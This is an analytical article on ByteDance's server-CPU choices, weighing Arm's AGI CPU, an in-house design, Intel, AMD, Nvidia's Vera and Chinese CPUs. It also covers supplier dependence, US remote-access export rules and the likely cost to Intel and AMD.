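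### Does the AGI CPU replace ByteDance's own chip or prepare for it?

The AGI CPU weakens the financial case for an in-house chip. Child expects a gross margin of about 30–40% on it, compared with 54% for AMD as a whole. If Arm could make a comparable CPU for $3,000, the unit cost assumed earlier for ByteDance, and sold it at a 35% margin, the price would be about $4,615. ByteDance would then save only $1,615 per chip by making its own, and would need nearly 186,000 chips, instead of 60,000, to recover a $300 million design cost.

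That calculation probably understates Arm's price, because the AGI CPU is a large chip made on an expensive process. Arm also wants margins above 50% on later versions. At a 50% margin, ByteDance would break even after 100,000 chips. But buying from Arm would spare ByteDance the risk of a failed tape-out and give it faster cores than it can license.

The timing suggests ByteDance doesn't see the AGI CPU as a replacement for its own chip. Chen reported on 29 June that the company was trying to speed up its own CPU, almost four weeks after Arm named ByteDance as a customer. The two chips also seem to have different uses. Volcano Engine is offering the AGI CPU to cloud customers, while Reuters' source said the in-house chip would support internal operations.

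Using the AGI CPU would also let ByteDance start moving its software to Arm early. Sandboxes are a good place to begin, because customers would quickly discover which ready-made packages fail on Arm. Most of this work would carry over to an in-house Arm CPU, though ByteDance would have to recompile everything for RISC-V.

ByteDance therefore probably bought the AGI CPU to meet demand in 2027 and gain experience with Arm, and still intended to build its own chip. If the November rules mean that no foundry can make the in-house design on time, the AGI CPU may end up replacing it.

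### Intel, AMD and Nvidia's Vera

Intel and AMD remain the easiest choice because their CPUs run ByteDance's existing x86 software. 彭 reports that Intel is shipping new server CPUs for dense, highly parallel work, made on its 18A process, and plans to release others on the improved 18A-P process in 2027. But both companies' prices and supply will remain a problem until production catches up with demand.

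Nvidia's Vera is an Arm-based server CPU with cores that Nvidia designed itself. Nvidia delivered the first Vera servers to Amazon's cloud division in August, according to 彭. IT之家 reports that the chip is also available on Oracle's cloud and in use at OpenAI.

Vera's main attraction is fast memory. ITPro's *Arm’s new CPU represents a major shift* gives memory speeds of 14 gigabytes a second for Vera and 6 for the AGI CPU. These figures must be per core, although ITPro says they are per chip, because the AGI CPU's 12 memory channels can carry about 845 gigabytes a second in total, or roughly 6 for each of its 136 cores. Vera's advantage would help most in work such as searching large document collections, where cores often wait for data.

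AMD claims that its newest CPU is up to 20% faster than Vera. ITPro notes that Vera also works best in Nvidia's own systems, while the AGI CPU can work with a wider range of hardware. The larger drawback for ByteDance is that buying Vera would make it more reliant on Nvidia, whose accelerators it already has trouble obtaining.

### Could ByteDance use Chinese CPUs?

China has several makers of server CPUs, with very different instruction sets and records.

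| Maker | Instruction set | Main server chips | Performance and availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | x86 | Up to 64 cores in the fourth generation | On sale; based on an early AMD design. Hygon has planned a 128-core successor |
| Huawei | Arm | Kunpeng 920, with 64 cores in 2019; Kunpeng 950, with up to 192 | Huawei scheduled the 950 for 2026 |
| Phytium | Arm | S5000C, with up to 64 cores | On sale, largely to government and state-owned customers |
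| Loongson | LoongArch, its own | 3C6000 series, with up to 64 cores | On sale since 2025; Loongson compares it with Intel server CPUs from 2021 |

These companies publish few results that allow a fair comparison with the newest Intel and AMD CPUs, and core counts are only a rough guide to performance. In the starting case for a million agents, ByteDance would need 4,688 CPUs with 128 cores each. With 64-core CPUs it would need 9,375, or more if those cores were slower. With the 192-core Kunpeng 950 it would need 3,125, if the cores were fast enough.

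Hygon's chips would be the simplest to adopt, since ByteDance could run most of its x86 programs on them unchanged. Kunpeng and Phytium chips would require Arm versions of those programs, but Volcano Engine is already preparing some for the AGI CPU. That work would be useful even if ByteDance never finished its own chip. Loongson's chips would be the hardest to adopt, because very little server software supports their instruction set.

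The US has put all four companies on its trade blacklist, making it very hard for them to use TSMC. Their newest CPUs therefore probably depend on SMIC or other Chinese foundries, and ByteDance's own CPU would face the same shortage of advanced capacity there. Chinese CPUs would save ByteDance the design cost and the wait for a tape-out, but they seem more useful as a backup for selected work than as a replacement for all the CPUs it buys from Intel and AMD.

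### Would an in-house CPU free ByteDance from US suppliers?

ByteDance would not become independent of outside suppliers on the current schedule. A finished CPU would replace some Intel and AMD products, but ByteDance would still need many other companies to make and deploy it. In the next table, only Qualcomm's role comes from a report about this CPU. The other companies are the usual or most likely suppliers for such a project.

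| What ByteDance needs | Likely supplier and country | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set and cores | Arm, UK | RISC-V, with a core from Alibaba (China) or ByteDance itself |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence, US | Empyrean and other Chinese companies, for part of the work |
| Design partner | Qualcomm, US | MediaTek (Taiwan) or a Chinese design company |
| Foundry | TSMC, Taiwan, or Samsung, South Korea | SMIC (China) |
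| Server memory | Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea; Micron, US | CXMT (China) |
| Accelerators for the same data centers | Nvidia, US | Huawei or Cambricon (China), or ByteDance's own |

**Cores.** An Arm license would leave ByteDance dependent on a British company and on British and US export rules. If the chip used Qualcomm's cores, Qualcomm's dispute with Arm would also matter. In October, a US jury found that Arm had breached parts of its license agreement with Qualcomm but awarded only $2 in damages, according to The Business Times. A judge still has to decide the disputes over royalties and future license terms.

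Engineers use **design software** to simulate the chip, place its transistors and check that a foundry can make it. In May 2025, the US told the leading suppliers to stop sales to China, then lifted the restrictions in early July. A similar cutoff could delay a correction or the next generation of the chip, but it would not stop a foundry from making a finished design. Chinese tools cover many of the steps, though replacing the whole set for an advanced CPU would be difficult.

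**Design partner.** MediaTek, an approved designer under the US rules, might be able to replace Qualcomm. A Chinese company could help ByteDance work with SMIC, but it could not clear the chip for production at TSMC or Samsung.

**Foundry.** This is the hardest supplier to replace, since a move to SMIC would add months to the project.

ByteDance could change memory suppliers more easily, since server CPUs use standard memory modules. CXMT makes DDR5, the current standard, but its output is limited and it would have many other Chinese customers.

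ByteDance could try to avoid American suppliers altogether by combining a RISC-V core, Chinese design software, SMIC and CXMT. It would have to solve the hardest problems of each at once, and SMIC's production line would still include American machines. Such a chip has little chance of entering mass production in 2027, though it might be a sensible project for the 2030s.

ByteDance's supply of in-house CPUs could be easier to interrupt than its supply of purchased ones. ByteDance can buy server CPUs as long as either Intel or AMD can sell to it, but it can make its own only if the core license, design software, partner and foundry are all available when it needs them. If each of these four had an independent 90% chance of staying available, the chance that all four would is about 66%. With two independent suppliers of finished CPUs, each with the same 90% chance, the chance that at least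 one would stay available is 99%.

Intel and AMD are not really independent alternatives, because one US order could stop both from selling to ByteDance. The in-house CPU would help then only if the order did not also stop its manufacture. It would offer better protection against commercial problems, such as a price increase or AMD favoring another customer.

### Why can't CPUs make up for missing accelerators?

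Reuters reported on 2 December 2026 that ByteDance is moving part of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips to its own AI chips and Chinese suppliers. The shift suggests that ByteDance is more worried about losing access to Nvidia's chips than about its supply of CPUs. Because the money is for accelerators, it is not evidence that the company is spending more on the CPU.

Chinese accelerators can already do some of the work. According to 聯合新聞網, Zhu Wenjia said in the 5 December speech that ByteDance had done the main training of its 2025 model Seed-OSS entirely on them and would use them for larger models. CPUs are much less suitable. Matching the peak arithmetic of one Nvidia H100 would take about 31 of the 136-core CPUs in the previous section's example. If each used 300 watts, they would need 9,300 watts, compared with 700 for the H100.

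The gap is smaller when a model answers one user at a time. The chip then spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory, and the H100 can read about four times as much data per second as the AGI CPU. A CPU can therefore run a small model reasonably well. Large-scale services process many requests together so they can use each parameter several times per read, and training involves even more arithmetic. Accelerators therefore keep their advantage in the work that matters most to ByteDance.

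The November rule also limits the accelerators that ByteDance can rent abroad. A supplier needs a license to provide controlled chips to a data center if it knows the site will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. With the newer B300, the limit is about 222 chips.

Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among connected sites. Data centers that already exceed it have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The deadline is therefore 17 February 2027. Banks are reconsidering a $1.2 billion loan for what would be ByteDance's largest data center outside China, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 聯合新聞網.

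The rule exempts computing used exclusively to recommend commercial products, services or content. TikTok's recommendation systems may qualify, but training Doubao or running it for the public would not. The 12 million TPP limit covers only controlled chips, so ordinary server CPUs do not count toward it. ByteDance could install as many of its CPUs abroad as local rules allowed, but supplying 12 million TPP would take about 23,300 of the example chips. They would use around 7 megawatts, compared with roughly half a megawatt for the H100s.

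More CPUs can help ByteDance only by making better use of the accelerators it has. If 1,000 accelerators were idle 20% of the time because the CPUs beside them were too slow, removing that delay would add as much output as 250 more accelerators running at the old 80% utilization. The benefit would end once the accelerators were fully busy.

### What would ByteDance's success cost Intel and AMD?

ByteDance's CPU purchases are not public, so any estimate of Intel and AMD's loss is rough. In the earlier example, ByteDance bought 200,000 CPUs a year at $8,000 each, or $1.6 billion in total. Replacing 60,000 of them with its own chips would cost Intel and AMD $480 million in annual sales. At Intel's recent data-center operating margin of 41.5%, the lost operating profit would be about $200 million.

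Counterpoint's forecast implies that data-center CPUs brought in about $34 billion worldwide in 2025. A loss of $480 million would be 1.4% of that, and a smaller share of the larger market expected in 2027. Even if ByteDance stopped buying from Intel and AMD, the loss would be less than 5% of the 2025 total. During a shortage, Intel and AMD would probably lose almost nothing, since other customers would buy the chips.

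The wider move to Arm is a much greater threat to Intel and AMD than ByteDance's own CPU. According to Zacks, Arm says its designs accounted for more than half of the servers at the largest hyperscalers in 2025, up from 15% in 2024, and expects the share to pass 60% by the end of 2026. Volcano Engine's adoption of the AGI CPU is part of that shift. Intel and AMD could therefore lose some of ByteDance's orders to Arm even if the in-house CPU never reaches mass production.
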